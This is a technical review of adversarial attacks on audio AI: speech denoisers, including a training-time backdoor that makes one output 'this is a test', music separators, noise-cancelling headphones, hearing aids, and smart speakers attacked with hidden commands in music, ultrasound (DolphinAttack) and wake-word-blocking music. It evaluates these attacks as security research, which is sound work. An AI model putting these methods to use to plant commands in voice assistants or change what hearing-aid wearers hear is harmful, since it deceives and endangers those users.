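Separate evidence shows that a denoiser can produce words that aren't in its input. One version of the training-time attack by Zhou and colleagues made the denoiser CMGAN output "this is a test" when given clean speech. Whisper transcribed exactly that phrase in 84% of cases for CMGAN and 46% for a second denoiser, FlowSE. An evasion attack is harder because it has to make a model that nobody has tampered with produce the words.

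### How the attack works

The attacker chooses a target recording $S$ and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises the squared error between the denoiser's output and the target, summed over all frequencies $q$ and time windows $n$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \sum_{q,n} \left| f(Y+\delta)_{q,n} - S_{q,n} \right|^2$$

Here $Y$ is the spectrogram of the noisy recording. Squared error works better for a targeted attack than for garbling speech, because the error is close to zero only when the output is nearly identical to the target.

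Two limits keep the perturbation down. One is a psychoacoustic gate, which uses the masking threshold $H$. For each cell, the program subtracts the perturbation's current level $D$ from $H$, adds a tolerance $\lambda$ and replaces negative results with zero:

$$\Phi^{*}_{q,n} = \max\left(H_{q,n} - D_{q,n} + \lambda,\; 0\right)$$

It then rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the gradient by them. For example, if the tolerance is 20 dB and a cell's threshold is 40 dB, a perturbation at 30 dB gives a $\Phi^{*}$ of 30, and the cell can keep changing. A perturbation at 65 dB gives a negative $\Phi^{*}$, so the gradient no longer changes that cell.

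The other limit caps the perturbation's total size, measured as Euclidean distance, at $\varepsilon$. If the cap is 10 and the perturbation has grown to 12.5, the program multiplies each of the perturbation's cells by 0.8.

The gate is looser than Schwarzer and colleagues' clipping, described in the previous section, because it stops a cell from growing but doesn't bring it back under the threshold. A tolerance of 20 dB also lets the perturbation grow to ten times the amplitude that the masking model predicts will be inaudible.

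### Results on 100 pairs

The team drew 100 random pairs of recordings of similar length, each with a noisy recording to attack and a clean recording of another sentence as the target. Each attack ran for 150 steps. Five versions of Whisper then transcribed the output, and the team averaged their WERs against the target sentence, so a low WER means the attack succeeded.

The table shows most of the settings. The SNR column compares the original recording with the perturbation, so higher values mean a quieter perturbation. POLQA predicts how listeners would rate speech quality, on a scale from 1 to nearly 5. Here it compares the recording with and without the perturbation.

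| Denoiser | Tolerance $\lambda$ (dB) | Energy cap $\varepsilon$ | WER against target | SNR (dB) | POLQA of attacked recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mapping | No gate | None | 0.02 | −2.9 | 1.34 |
| Direct mapping | 40 | 10 | 0.20 | 10.0 | 2.98 |
| Direct mapping | 20 | 10 | 0.20 | 12.9 | 3.19 |
| Direct mapping | 10 | 10 | 0.49 | 12.1 | 3.05 |
| Direct mapping | 0 | 10 | 1.37 | 7.9 | 2.55 |
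| Direct mapping | 20 | 6 | 0.45 | 21.2 | 4.03 |
| Direct mapping | 20 | 3 | 1.17 | 32.5 | 4.59 |
| Mask | 20 | 10 | 0.23 | 12.9 | 3.14 |
| Mask | 0 | 10 | 1.34 | 8.5 | 2.58 |
| Diffusion | No gate | None | 0.47 | −11.0 | 1.12 |
| Diffusion | 40 | 10 | 0.71 | 6.6 | 2.72 |
| Diffusion | 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 7.9 | 2.80 |
| Diffusion | 10 | 10 | 1.15 | 10.3 | 3.17 |

With no limits on the perturbation, the attack on direct mapping is nearly perfect. But the perturbation then has about twice the power of the whole recording, so anyone in earshot would notice it.

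With a tolerance of 20 dB and a cap of 10, the perturbation has about a twentieth of the recording's power, and Whisper still transcribes most of the target words from the output of the direct-mapping and mask models. But a POLQA score of about 3.2 suggests that the recording sounds clearly worse. A cap of 3 nearly eliminates this loss of quality, but the attack then fails. WER can exceed 1 because inserted words count as errors. No setting in the table makes the perturbation hard to hear and still gets most of the target words right. The best compromise is a cap of 6, which gives a POLQA score of 4.03 and a WER of 0.45.

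The WER also varies a lot between pairs. For direct mapping with a tolerance of 20 dB and a cap of 10, its standard deviation is 1.02, five times the average. One pair with a WER of 10 and 99 pairs with a WER of 0.1 would give roughly these numbers, so the attack may work better on a typical pair than the average suggests. Even when the words were intelligible, they didn't sound natural. DistillMOS, a network that rates speech quality, gave these outputs an average of 2.5, compared with 4.2 for the attack without limits.

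Tightening the tolerance from 20 to 0 dB unexpectedly made the perturbation louder overall and lowered the POLQA score, perhaps because the gate never brings a cell's level back down. The measured scores are therefore a safer guide to audibility than the tolerance. A listening test would be safer still, but the team didn't run one.

The attack also changes the spectrogram directly. Because the spectrogram's windows overlap, an altered spectrogram may not correspond exactly to any playable sound. Converting it to audio and back could weaken the perturbation, and the team doesn't report testing this. They also didn't play the perturbation through a loudspeaker.

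### Does randomness protect the diffusion model?

The attack on the diffusion model mostly failed. With a tolerance of 20 dB and a cap of 10, the word error rate (WER) between the model's output and the attacker's target sentence was still 0.80, and two unrelated sentences would have a WER of around 1. The attack also used a louder perturbation than the attacks on the other two models needed.

Randomness could explain this, because an attacker fits the perturbation to one run of the model, and the next run uses different random numbers. To test this, Makarov and colleagues kept the random numbers fixed throughout the attack, which makes the diffusion model deterministic. With no limits on the perturbation, this lowered the WER from 0.47 to 0.27. Direct mapping, which uses the same network without diffusion, had a WER of 0.02. Randomness therefore seems to account for a little under half of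 the gap between diffusion and direct mapping. The rest could come from the way diffusion generates speech, or from the difficulty of optimising through 25 steps in only 150 iterations.

The attack also worked better when the denoiser used fewer steps. With normal randomness, the WER against the attacker's target was 0.22 for 15 steps and 0.57 for 35. This is a problem for phones and headsets, where a denoiser has to keep up with live speech and fewer steps save time.

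The study also trained separate models with different maximum noise levels, and those with more noise were easier to attack, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that randomness protects the model. The WER was 0.69 at a level of 0.3, 0.47 at the standard 0.5 and 0.28 at 0.7. Perhaps a model that starts from a noisier spectrogram has to generate more of the speech itself, which would give the attacker more scope to change it, but the study didn't test this. In all these comparisons, the perturbation had about 5 to 34 times the power of the recording, so the results may not hold for quiet perturbations.

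A better attacker would average over several random draws before each step, as in expectation over transformation. Makarov and colleagues used new random numbers at each iteration but don't report averaging. With ten draws per iteration, 150 iterations and 25 diffusion steps, an attack would need 37,500 passes through the network for one clip, ten times as many as without averaging, plus the gradient calculations. This would be slow but feasible for a recording.

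Research on images suggests that averaging over random draws would help an attacker, but only partly. The DiffPure defence adds random noise to an image and has a diffusion model remove it before a classifier processes the image. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that averaging over ten draws reduced the classifier's accuracy on attacked images from 69% to 56%. In their tests of two related purifiers, most of the protection disappeared only when the attacker knew every random number in advance.

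*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) traces how estimates of DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell as the attacks improved. The original paper reported 71%, later work with full gradients and averaging found about 46%, and an attacker who knew the random numbers reduced it to 17%. Liu and Wei explain that averaging falls short because the average direction over many runs usually isn't the best direction for any particular run. *ADBM* (2024) likewise reports no further gain from more draws or iterations. However, *TARO* (2026) used a different kind of perturbation, making broad, smooth changes to the image optimised with 20 draws per step, and reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to zero.

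There is less evidence for audio. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) reports that the diffusion purifier AudioPure stayed effective no matter how many draws the attacker averaged over, but DiffPure's early results also looked good. The computation required still limits such tests, which is why *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) used only eight draws and 20 iterations.

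In all these studies, the attacker only had to change a classifier's decision. Replacing a whole sentence is harder, so a diffusion denoiser may resist attack better than DiffPure did. Still, a WER of 0.80 against an attacker who didn't average is weak evidence for Makarov and colleagues' claim that diffusion is robust "by design".

### Why Schwarzer's listeners barely heard the target

For their own attempt to replace one utterance with another, Schwarzer and colleagues again used STOI and maximised

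$$\mathrm{STOI}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y'\big) - \mathrm{STOI}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $y'$ is the target speech and $y$ the original. This rewards output that resembles the target more than the original. They tried targets from the same speaker, from other speakers and from voice-cloning software, but only those from the same speaker worked.

Even then, the success was mostly in the scores, not in what listeners could hear. Some outputs had a STOI above 0.5 against the target, yet a listener could hear at most "a faint robotic hint" of it. Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that a low STOI reliably indicates unintelligible speech, but a high one doesn't guarantee that speech is intelligible. One likely reason is that STOI largely ignores how strong the rises and falls in energy are, so an optimiser can raise the score by producing faint fluctuations in the right rhythm.

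Makarov's result is less open to this objection. The attack minimised squared error and never used Whisper, so it could not exploit Whisper's weaknesses. When the perturbation was unlimited, the output from direct mapping also scored 4.1 on POLQA against the target, so people would almost certainly understand it. With a tolerance of 20 dB and a cap of 10, the score was only 1.8. Whisper may recover words that a listener would miss in speech this distorted.

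Loudness could explain much of the difference between the studies. Schwarzer and colleagues kept every cell 12 dB below the masking threshold, while Makarov's best-balanced settings allowed 20 dB above it. These limits differ by 32 dB, or a factor of 40 in amplitude, although the teams calculate and enforce them differently. When Makarov and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, their attack failed on both direct mapping and the mask. So neither study has shown that an attacker can change the words with noise that people don't notice.

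An older experiment by Dong and colleagues fits this pattern. They attacked the denoiser MetricGAN+ and got a speech recogniser to transcribe the target sentence word for word, even though a different person spoke it. Across several noise levels, the average word error rate was 34%. But they tested only one pair of recordings, again without a masking model.

The studies also differ in their models, background noise and number of iterations, so these could explain the different results, as could loudness and the choice of objective. An experiment to settle the question would test both objectives on the same denoisers, including a diffusion model attacked with averaging. It would apply the same strict masking limit to every attack and vary that limit from 20 dB above the masking threshold to 16 dB below it. Listeners would write down what they hear in the output without knowing the target,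 because people who expect a sentence can often hear it in noise. Other listeners would compare the recordings with and without the perturbation. The attack is a practical threat only if, at some limit, the first group understands the target and the second can't hear the perturbation.

### Attacks on speech and music separation

A source separator splits a recording into its parts, such as one voice and everything else. Takahashi, Inoue and Mitsufuji (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on audio source separation*, attacked two open-source music separators, Open-Unmix and the music version of Demucs. They looked for quiet noise that would make the extracted vocals differ as much as possible from what the model normally extracts, so they didn't need a clean recording of the singer.

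To hide the noise, the attack limited its power relative to the music in each short stretch of time. Twelve people tried to tell the altered clips from the originals and were right 52.8% of the time, close to chance. They were right 75.9% of the time when the attack used an ordinary limit on the noise's total size and did the same damage to the vocals.

In another test, noise about 37 dB below the music reduced the quality of the extracted vocals by 5.8 dB for Demucs and 2.7 dB for Open-Unmix. The noise transferred poorly to other models. Noise made for Demucs reduced quality by only 0.2 dB for Open-Unmix and 1.2 dB for a second version of Demucs with different weights.

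The attacks made the singer quieter or let more of the other instruments leak through. Takahashi and colleagues never found the models creating unrelated sounds, even though the objective would have rewarded it and Demucs computes its output directly instead of masking the input. They suspect that such networks learn to work like masks internally. If so, a direct-mapping model may produce a narrower range of outputs than its architecture allows, which would help explain why Makarov's mask model was almost as easy to attack.

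This suggests a simpler way to change the words that features such as the iPhone's Voice Isolation output. If a second person is talking in the room, the attacker only needs the model to suppress the user's voice and let the other voice through, rather than invent a sentence. None of these studies tested this attack on speech or on a commercial product.

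## Is active noise cancellation in headphones open to the same attack?

Most headphones are probably not open to the same attack, because the part that cancels the noise usually has no neural network. Hilgemann, Chatzimoustafa and Jax explain in *Data-Driven Uncertainty Modeling for Robust Feedback Active Noise Control in Headphones* (2024) that active noise cancellation now runs on fixed or adaptive digital filters. Researchers are adding neural networks to it, though, and these could share some of a speech denoiser's weaknesses.

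As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an adversarial attack on ANC, with or without a network, or on a working hearing aid. Claims about what an attacker could do to these devices are therefore inferred from how the devices work. The available measurements come from ordinary performance tests.

### How a headphone makes anti-noise

The Japanese telecoms company NTT calls the outer microphone of an ANC earphone the reference microphone and the inner one, which picks up any noise the system missed, the error microphone. A feedforward controller works from the outer microphone and a feedback controller from the inner one. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Guided DNN-Based Controller Fusion for Robust Fixed-Parameter Active Noise Control*, write the signals as

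$$d(n) = p(n) * x(n), \qquad e(n) = d(n) + s(n) * y(n)$$

Here $x$ is the reference signal and $d$ is the noise that reaches the ear. The primary path $p$ describes how the noise changes on its way there. The controller sends $y$ to the loudspeaker, and the secondary path $s$ describes how that sound changes between the loudspeaker and the error microphone. The error $e$ is the sound that remains after cancellation, which is ideally zero.

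In the simplest feedforward controller, $y$ is a weighted sum of recent reference samples, $y(n) = \sum_k w_k\, x(n-k)$. A fixed filter keeps the weights $w_k$ its designers chose, while an adaptive filter adjusts them as it runs. The standard method for adjusting them is the filtered-x least-mean-squares algorithm (FxLMS).

FxLMS tries to reduce the squared error $e(n)^2$. If the weights change slowly, the anti-noise at the ear is close to $\sum_k w_k\, x'(n-k)$, where $x' = s * x$ is the reference signal filtered through the secondary path. The squared error then changes with $w_k$ at the rate $2\,e(n)\,x'(n-k)$, so the algorithm moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

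$$w_k(n+1) = w_k(n) - \mu\, e(n)\, x'(n-k)$$

The step size $\mu$ includes the factor of 2. With $\mu = 0.01$, an error of 0.1 and a filtered reference sample of 0.5, the weight falls by 0.0005. This is gradient descent, as in the attacks on denoisers, but here the device applies it to its own weights to reduce the error.

### How precise the timing has to be

Suppose the anti-noise is exactly as loud as the noise, but its phase is off by an angle $\varphi$. For a steady tone, the amplitude that remains, as a fraction of the original, is

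$$2\sin(\varphi/2)$$

| Phase error | Amplitude left | Change in level | Delay at 100 Hz | Delay at 1 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | −15 dB | 0.28 ms | 0.03 ms |
| 30° | 0.52 | −6 dB | 0.83 ms | 0.08 ms |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0 dB | 1.67 ms | 0.17 ms |
| 90° | 1.41 | +3 dB | 2.50 ms | 0.25 ms |
| 180° | 2.00 | +6 dB | 5.00 ms | 0.50 ms |

At 1 kHz, a delay of 0.17 milliseconds in the cancelling signal eliminates the noise reduction, and a longer delay, up to a point, makes the noise louder. Sound travels about 6 cm in that time, less than half the width of a head. At 100 Hz, the same delay causes a phase error of only 6 degrees and still allows a reduction of about 20 dB, which is one reason ANC works well on engine hum.

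Loudness errors matter less. If the timing is perfect and the anti-noise is 1 dB too loud, the remaining noise is still 18 dB below the original.

The table also shows that an attacker who disrupts the phase can at most double the noise's original amplitude, an increase of 6 dB, as long as the anti-noise is no louder than the noise. On a train, the wearer would hear the engine get louder.

### Attacking a filter that has no network

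A fixed filter is linear, so its response to noise plus a perturbation is the sum of its responses to each. Linearity alone doesn't make it safe, since the simple linear classifier at the start of the report was easy to attack. But a filter, unlike a classifier, doesn't make a decision that a small shift in a score could change. A carefully aligned perturbation might produce a brief click, but its total energy at the ear can't exceed its original energy times the system's largest amplification at any frequency.

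Suppose ANC reduces the noise by 20 dB, and the attacker adds a sound 30 dB below the original noise at the one frequency where the system amplifies by 10 dB. The added sound ends up as loud as the remaining noise. The wearer might notice a faint whistle, but the rest of the cancellation works as before.

Some amplification is unavoidable in a feedback system. Hilgemann and colleagues express the noise that remains, as a fraction of the noise without ANC, as

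$$S = \frac{1}{1+L}$$

where $L$ is the combined response of the controller and the path from loudspeaker to microphone. If $L$ is 9 at some frequency, a tenth of the amplitude remains. If $L$ is −0.5, the amplitude doubles. As $L$ approaches −1, the result grows without limit, and a loop that reaches this point can become unstable and howl.

The outside sound doesn't appear in $L$, so no sound can destabilise a fixed linear loop unless it is loud enough to overload the microphone, amplifier or loudspeaker. The headphone's fit does affect $L$. In Hilgemann and colleagues' measurements, pressing the ear cups against a dummy head raised the path's response by more than 6 dB. A 6 dB increase doubles $L$, which would take it from −0.5 to −1 in a badly designed controller.

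The team measured this variation on two Bose models, the over-ear QC45 and the in-ear QC20, after replacing the manufacturer's ANC electronics with their own. They took 222 measurements on the QC45 and 166 on the QC20, with loose, normal and tight fits, and designed four controllers to stay stable across all of these measurements. Even with leaks and blocked cushions, they couldn't make any of the controllers unstable.

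The most cautious design reduced pink noise by 10 to 20 dB between 100 and 800 Hz for 21 people wearing the QC45. At 300 Hz its reduction averaged about 11 dB. The best design reached 29 dB but amplified sounds above 1 kHz more than the cautious one did. These results are good evidence that a carefully designed loop keeps working when the fit changes, but they don't cover Bose's own controllers or sounds chosen to disrupt the loop.

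An attacker has more ways to interfere with an adaptive filter, because past sounds determine its current weights. A loud sound can make the weight updates too large. With a single weight and a constant $x'$, each update multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \mu x'^2$. If $\mu x'^2$ is normally 0.05, the error shrinks by 5% per update. A sound 20 dB louder raises $\mu x'^2$ to 5, so the error quadruples with each update. The normalised version of the algorithm, FxNLMS, prevents this by dividing the step size by the signal's recent power.

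The estimate of the secondary path is another weak point. For a steady tone and small steps, the filter's progress toward the solution is proportional to the cosine of the estimate's phase error. If the error exceeds 90 degrees, the filter moves away from the solution and the noise grows. Bai and colleagues list errors in this estimate and rapid acoustic changes among the reasons adaptive ANC can become unstable, and note that headphones commonly use fixed filters instead. An attacker could try to exploit the adaptation by playing a tone from one side until the filter settles, then switching to the other side. The wearer would hear the tone return after each switch, but would probably also notice that someone was playing it.

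The closest published attack targets networks of sensors that exchange estimates. In *Resilient Distributed Diffusion in Networks with Adversaries* (2020), an attacker makes a sensor's least-mean-squares filter converge to a wrong estimate. The attack works only if the attacker knows the sensor's previous estimate and the sensor stops giving weight to its honest neighbours. It doesn't apply to headphones, because they don't take estimates from neighbours.

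A sound that reaches the reference microphone but not the ear could be more effective, because the headphone would play anti-noise with nothing to cancel. Ultrasound might do this if the microphone's electronics distorted it into an audible frequency. The earphones in *UltrasonicSpheres* (2025) deliberately turn ultrasound into audible speech, while people without them hear nothing. Nobody appears to have tried to attack ANC this way.

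An attacker who can run software on the phone has simpler options than attacking ANC. The malware experiments in *On the Feasibility of Acoustic Attacks Using Commodity Smart Devices* (2020) made headphones exceed recommended sound levels at 100 Hz and at all three high frequencies tested, without involving ANC. SoundGuys also lists noise-cancelling models from Sony, Google and other makers that are affected by a security flaw in Fast Pair, Google's Bluetooth pairing system. Fixing the flaw requires a firmware update.

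### Networks that choose the filter

One way to use a neural network in noise cancellation is to have it classify the noise and pick the best of several pre-trained filters. Luo, Shi and colleagues compared several networks for this task in *Performance Evaluation of Selective Fixed-filter Active Noise Control* (2022). One of them works at Huawei, which suggests commercial interest but doesn't show that any product uses the method. In *Directional Selective Fixed-Filter Active Noise Control Based on a Convolutional Neural Network* (2026), the network also estimates the direction of the noise.

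An ordinary evasion attack would apply to a headphone that uses a classifier to choose its filter. The attacker adds a quiet sound that makes the network classify a train as an office, or noise from the left as noise from the right, and the headphone loads the wrong filter. Timing should be easier than in an attack on live speech, because engine hum changes slowly and the attacker can record it beforehand. A short perturbation played in a loop might be enough, if the attacker optimised it to work no matter where in the loop the classifier's input begins.

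The damage has a limit, because the network can only choose from the filters it has. In Bai and colleagues' design, a network mixes the filters instead of picking one, with positive weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1. While the weights stay constant, the remaining noise from this part of the system is

$$e = \sum_i \beta_i\, e_i$$

where $e_i$ is what filter $i$ would leave if it ran alone. No choice of weights can therefore leave more noise than the worst single filter. If one filter leaves a tenth of the amplitude and another doubles it, an equal mixture leaves at most 1.05 times the original. The wearer would hear the hum return, about as loud as with ANC switched off.

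In *Deep Generative Fixed-filter Active Noise Control* (2023), a network combines partial filters into a new one, so this limit may not apply unless its weights obey the same rule. Some designs could also recover from a wrong choice. A hybrid described in *Active Speech Enhancement* (2025) selects a filter and then adjusts it with FxNLMS, so a successful attack might last only until the filter adapts again.

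Filter selection can also fail without an attacker. In *Subband Architecture Aided Selective Fixed-Filter Active Noise Control*, Liang, Mak and Lee (2025) note that the selective fixed-filter method handles only a limited range of noises and works less well when the noise has an uneven spectrum. An attacker could look for such a sound by ear, without knowing the network's weights.

### Networks that generate the anti-noise

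Other designs use a network as the controller itself, so it computes the loudspeaker signal directly. This comes closest to the attack on denoisers. With white-box access, an attacker could use projected gradient descent to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; \left\| p * (x+\delta) + s * f(x+\delta) \right\|^2$$

where $f$ is the network and $\delta$ a perturbation below the masking threshold. Unlike a fixed filter, $f$ is nonlinear, so a faint $\delta$ could change the anti-noise for everything else in the room. The wearer might hear the original noise, a louder version of it or new sounds from the loudspeaker, limited mainly by what the loudspeaker and any volume limiter allow. A loud enough output could also drown out speech.

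The attacker would need to get the phase right at both microphones, to within a fraction of a millisecond at 1 kHz. Sound from the attacker's loudspeaker would also take a different path to the ear than sound from the noise source, which the formula above ignores. Random head movements would make the attack even harder.

Bai and colleagues' simulations show how such a controller can fail on its own. They trained a small network on eight acoustic paths, and it produced almost no noise reduction on one of them because that path differed so much from the others. Adding the mixture of filters, which also uses the error microphone, improved the result considerably. A later version averaged 19 dB of reduction between 50 Hz and 5 kHz over six five-second cases, but the team had trained it on the complete dataset, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar conditions. In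 a separate test where both the noise and the two paths were unseen, an eight-filter version did better than the alternatives.

This eight-filter controller has 28,570 parameters, about a thousandth as many as the denoiser Demucs, so it could plausibly run on a headphone chip. The recordings come from a public challenge whose organisers also provide a baseline network, so researchers could try the attack in simulation.

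Some learned controllers aim to cancel noise but leave speech audible, as in *Speech-preserving active noise control* (2026). An attacker could try to make such a controller cancel speech instead, so that the wearer misses somebody speaking. The attack would probably succeed only partly, because much of what makes speech intelligible lies at 1 kHz and above, where timing constraints make cancellation difficult.

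### Transparency modes and hearing aids

A transparency mode plays outside sound into the ear, and an adaptive one changes what it lets through. *Semantic Hearing* (2023) describes a research prototype in which a neural network extracts the sounds a wearer wants to hear and plays them through a Sony WH-1000XM4 with ANC on. The attack on denoisers applies more directly to this design than to ANC alone, because the ANC and ear cups suppress the original sound and the wearer depends on the network's version. A successful attack could garble a voice or remove a siren the wearer had chosen to hear.

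Many ANC systems adapt using a microphone inside the ear cup, so the prototype's playback could also disturb the noise cancellation. An attack on the network might therefore affect both the playback and the noise cancellation, although the test with the Sony headphones showed that the prototype and the ANC could work together.

Hearing aids have used machine learning for more than two decades to classify the surroundings and adjust their settings, according to *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition*. An attack that fooled the classifier would make the hearing aid apply the wrong settings. *Environmental Noise Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks with Input Transform* describes how naturally occurring errors of this kind make speech harder to understand, because the hearing aid treats noise as a voice or removes a voice along with the noise.

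Newer hearing aids can also contain a neural denoiser, and they seem the most exposed of the devices discussed here. *Restoring speech intelligibility for hearing aid users with deep learning* points out that older single-microphone noise reduction didn't make speech more intelligible. The review *Speech Perception in Noise* describes a deep-learning system that brought hearing-aid users closer to the performance of people with normal hearing. Wearers who rely more on such a system lose more when it fails. Makarov and colleagues give hearing aids as an example of a device in which an attacker might change the words the wearer hears, but they didn't test one.

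A person with severe hearing loss hears little of the sound that bypasses the device, so the attacker mainly has to hide the perturbation from other people in the room. If the attack worked, the wearer would hear garbled speech while everyone around them heard a normal conversation. The attacker would still face the obstacles that stopped the hidden attacks on live speech, above all not knowing what words come next.

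## Which attacks on smart speakers have worked through the air?

A smart speaker is in one way an easier target than a hearing aid, because an attacker can play a whole command when nobody is talking and doesn't have to guess what the user will say next. Researchers have made commercial speakers accept commands hidden in music or carried by ultrasound or light. Only the music attack makes the speech recogniser fail, since the other two deliver an ordinary spoken command in a form people can't hear.

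### What a room does to a perturbation

A perturbation played aloud picks up echoes from the room, as it did in the simulated attacks on denoisers. In a real room, the loudspeaker also adds noise, and the loudspeaker and microphone both reproduce some frequencies more strongly than others. The device may then adjust the volume or remove noise.

Sound at 4,000 Hz has a wavelength of about 8.6 cm. If an echo travels 4.3 cm farther than the direct sound, it arrives in opposite phase and partly cancels the direct sound, while at other frequencies the same echo makes the sound stronger. People still understand speech altered in this way, and so do recognisers trained on recordings from real rooms. A perturbation is more fragile because the room alters all of the thousands of small changes whose exact size and sign it depends on.

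### From files to rooms

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how well an attack can work when the audio goes directly to the recogniser instead of through the air. The attack used white-box access to DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that divides audio into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter and for a blank. DeepSpeech then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so the sequence "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". The attack uses gradient descent to raise the combined probability of all the sequences that reduce to the attacker's phrase, while keeping the perturbation small.

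The attack succeeded for all 100 recordings, each with ten different target phrases. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below the original recording's, or about 1/35 of its amplitude. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing was easier and worked with a perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech.

None of these attacks worked when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. Even slight random noise added to the file stopped them. Carlini and Wagner could make a perturbation withstand such noise by using expectation over transformation, but it had to be about 10 dB louder. To withstand MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used the masking threshold to make perturbations in files practically inaudible. They also made perturbations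 that withstood echoes, but only in simulated rooms.

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, by hiding commands in songs and playing them aloud. To make the commands work through the air, they included random noise in the optimisation, which simulated noise from the loudspeakers and surroundings. They knew of no product that used Kaldi, so they recorded the songs with an iPhone 6S and fed the recordings to the recogniser. At 1.5 metres in a large meeting room, the success rate was between 60% and 96%, depending on the loudspeaker and the command. They calculated this rate from the share of words transcribed correctly, so 60% doesn't mean that six commands in ten would have worked.

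The attack had to be much louder to work through the air. In files, the perturbation had 1 to 4% of the song's power, but the version for playing aloud had about 70%. In an online survey of 204 people, about 65% of responses to the louder versions reported something abnormal, often noise that people blamed on the loudspeaker, but nobody identified a command.

Yuan and colleagues also tested their attack on the commercial voice-typing app iFLYTEK Input, using several phones. The app transcribed "open the door" and "good night" every time, but never "airplane mode on". It also transcribed "open the door" from a YouTube video played up to half a metre away and from a simulated radio broadcast. The app only typed the words, whereas a smart speaker would have acted on them.

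### Hidden commands on commercial speakers

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked a Google Home Mini, a first-generation Amazon Echo, and the Google Assistant and Microsoft Cortana apps on phones. They didn't have the weights of these products' speech recognisers, so they sent about 1,500 audio clips to each company's online transcription service and trained a small local model on the results. They then computed perturbations that worked on both this model and Kaldi, assuming that each company's online service and device used similar recognisers.

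The attack worked less well without the queries. When the team used two local models not trained on the company's answers, one of four commands worked on Google Assistant and none worked on Google Home.

With the full method, the team found a working clip for 49 of 50 commands. Ten of the 50 were for an IBM transcription service, which the team fed phone recordings, so the result for actual voice assistants was 39 of 40. However, a clip counted as working if the device obeyed it at least twice within 30 plays, a success rate as low as 7%. Most clips did better, and 38 of the 50 commands worked in more than a third of plays.

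In a separate test, the team compared the clips with the simpler method of mixing a normal spoken command into the same song at about the same level. The loudspeaker was 5 to 15 cm from the device. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) here is the level of the song relative to whatever was added to it.

| Device | Command | SNR (dB) | Successes in 10, *Devil's Whisper* | Successes in 10, spoken command in song |
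|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | Take a picture | 6.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Google Assistant | Navigate to my home | 12.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Google Home Mini | Turn off the light | 10.7 | 7 | 0 |
| Google Home Mini | Play music | 11.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Cortana | Open the website | 12.0 | 8 | 0 |
| Cortana | Make it warmer | 9.3 | 9 | 0 |
| Amazon Echo | Turn off the computer | 14.3 | 7 | 0 |
| Amazon Echo | Call my wife | 10.8 | 3 | 0 |

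In seven of the eight cases, the optimised perturbation worked but an equally quiet spoken command didn't, so the devices weren't simply picking up faint speech. The *CommanderSong* clips, which the earlier team had fitted to Kaldi alone, failed in every attempt.

An attacker can partly make up for a low success rate by repeating the clip. If a clip works three times in ten and each attempt is independent, three plays give a 66% chance of at least one success. Distance is a bigger limitation. One command reached the Echo from 2 metres and another reached Cortana from half a metre, but the comparison in the table used much shorter distances.

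On average, 66% of listeners heard noise in the music and 16% thought somebody was talking. Nobody made out more than half of a command on first hearing, and 1.4% did on the second. The team warns on its demonstration page, *devil whisper*, that the commands become easier to hear once people know what they are.

This result seems to conflict with Schwarzer and colleagues' finding that their perturbations did not transfer between denoisers. Loudness may again explain part of the difference, since people could hear the music perturbations. The attackers who used music could also query a very similar model before they started.

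### Keeping a speaker from waking up

A smart speaker normally ignores speech until it detects a wake word such as "Alexa". An attacker can try to block this detection, so that the speaker ignores its owner.

*Adversarial Music* (2019) describes an over-the-air attack on Alexa. The team built an imitation of the wake-word detector from published details and used it to compute a sequence of musical notes. When played in the room, the music kept the real Alexa from responding to its wake word. Popular guitar music at the same volume didn't, which suggests that the attack did not work simply by drowning out the word.

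The attacker only has to stop the speaker from recognizing one known word, whereas a hidden command has to make it recognize several. The harm is also smaller, since most users would turn the music off or repeat themselves, but it would be more serious for somebody who relies on the speaker to call for help.

### Ultrasound

Microphones can turn ultrasound into audible sound because their output isn't exactly proportional to the sound pressure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model the output with a small squared term:

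$$s_{\mathrm{out}} = A\,s + B\,s^2$$

Let $m(t)$ be a recorded voice command and let the incoming ultrasound, with frequency $f$, carry it as changes in loudness:

$$s(t) = \big(1+m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f t)$$

Since $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos 2\theta)$, the squared term becomes

$$B\,s^2 = \frac{B}{2}\big(1+m(t)\big)^2 + \frac{B}{2}\big(1+m(t)\big)^2\cos(4\pi f t)$$

The device has a filter that removes everything above the range of hearing. This eliminates $A\,s$, which lies around $f$, and the last part of the squared term, which lies around $2f$. What remains is

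$$\frac{B}{2} + B\,m(t) + \frac{B}{2}\,m(t)^2$$

The constant makes no sound, the middle term is the command, and the last term is distortion. For a pure tone with an amplitude of 0.5, the distortion contains a tone at twice the frequency and one-eighth the strength of the intended tone. The filter can't stop the attack because the command is already at audible frequencies when the signal reaches the filter.

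The squared term also helps explain the attack's short range. Halving the ultrasound's amplitude at the microphone cuts the recovered command's amplitude to a quarter. Playing the ultrasound louder eventually makes the attack noticeable, because the loudspeaker also has a squared term and starts to produce the command as audible sound.

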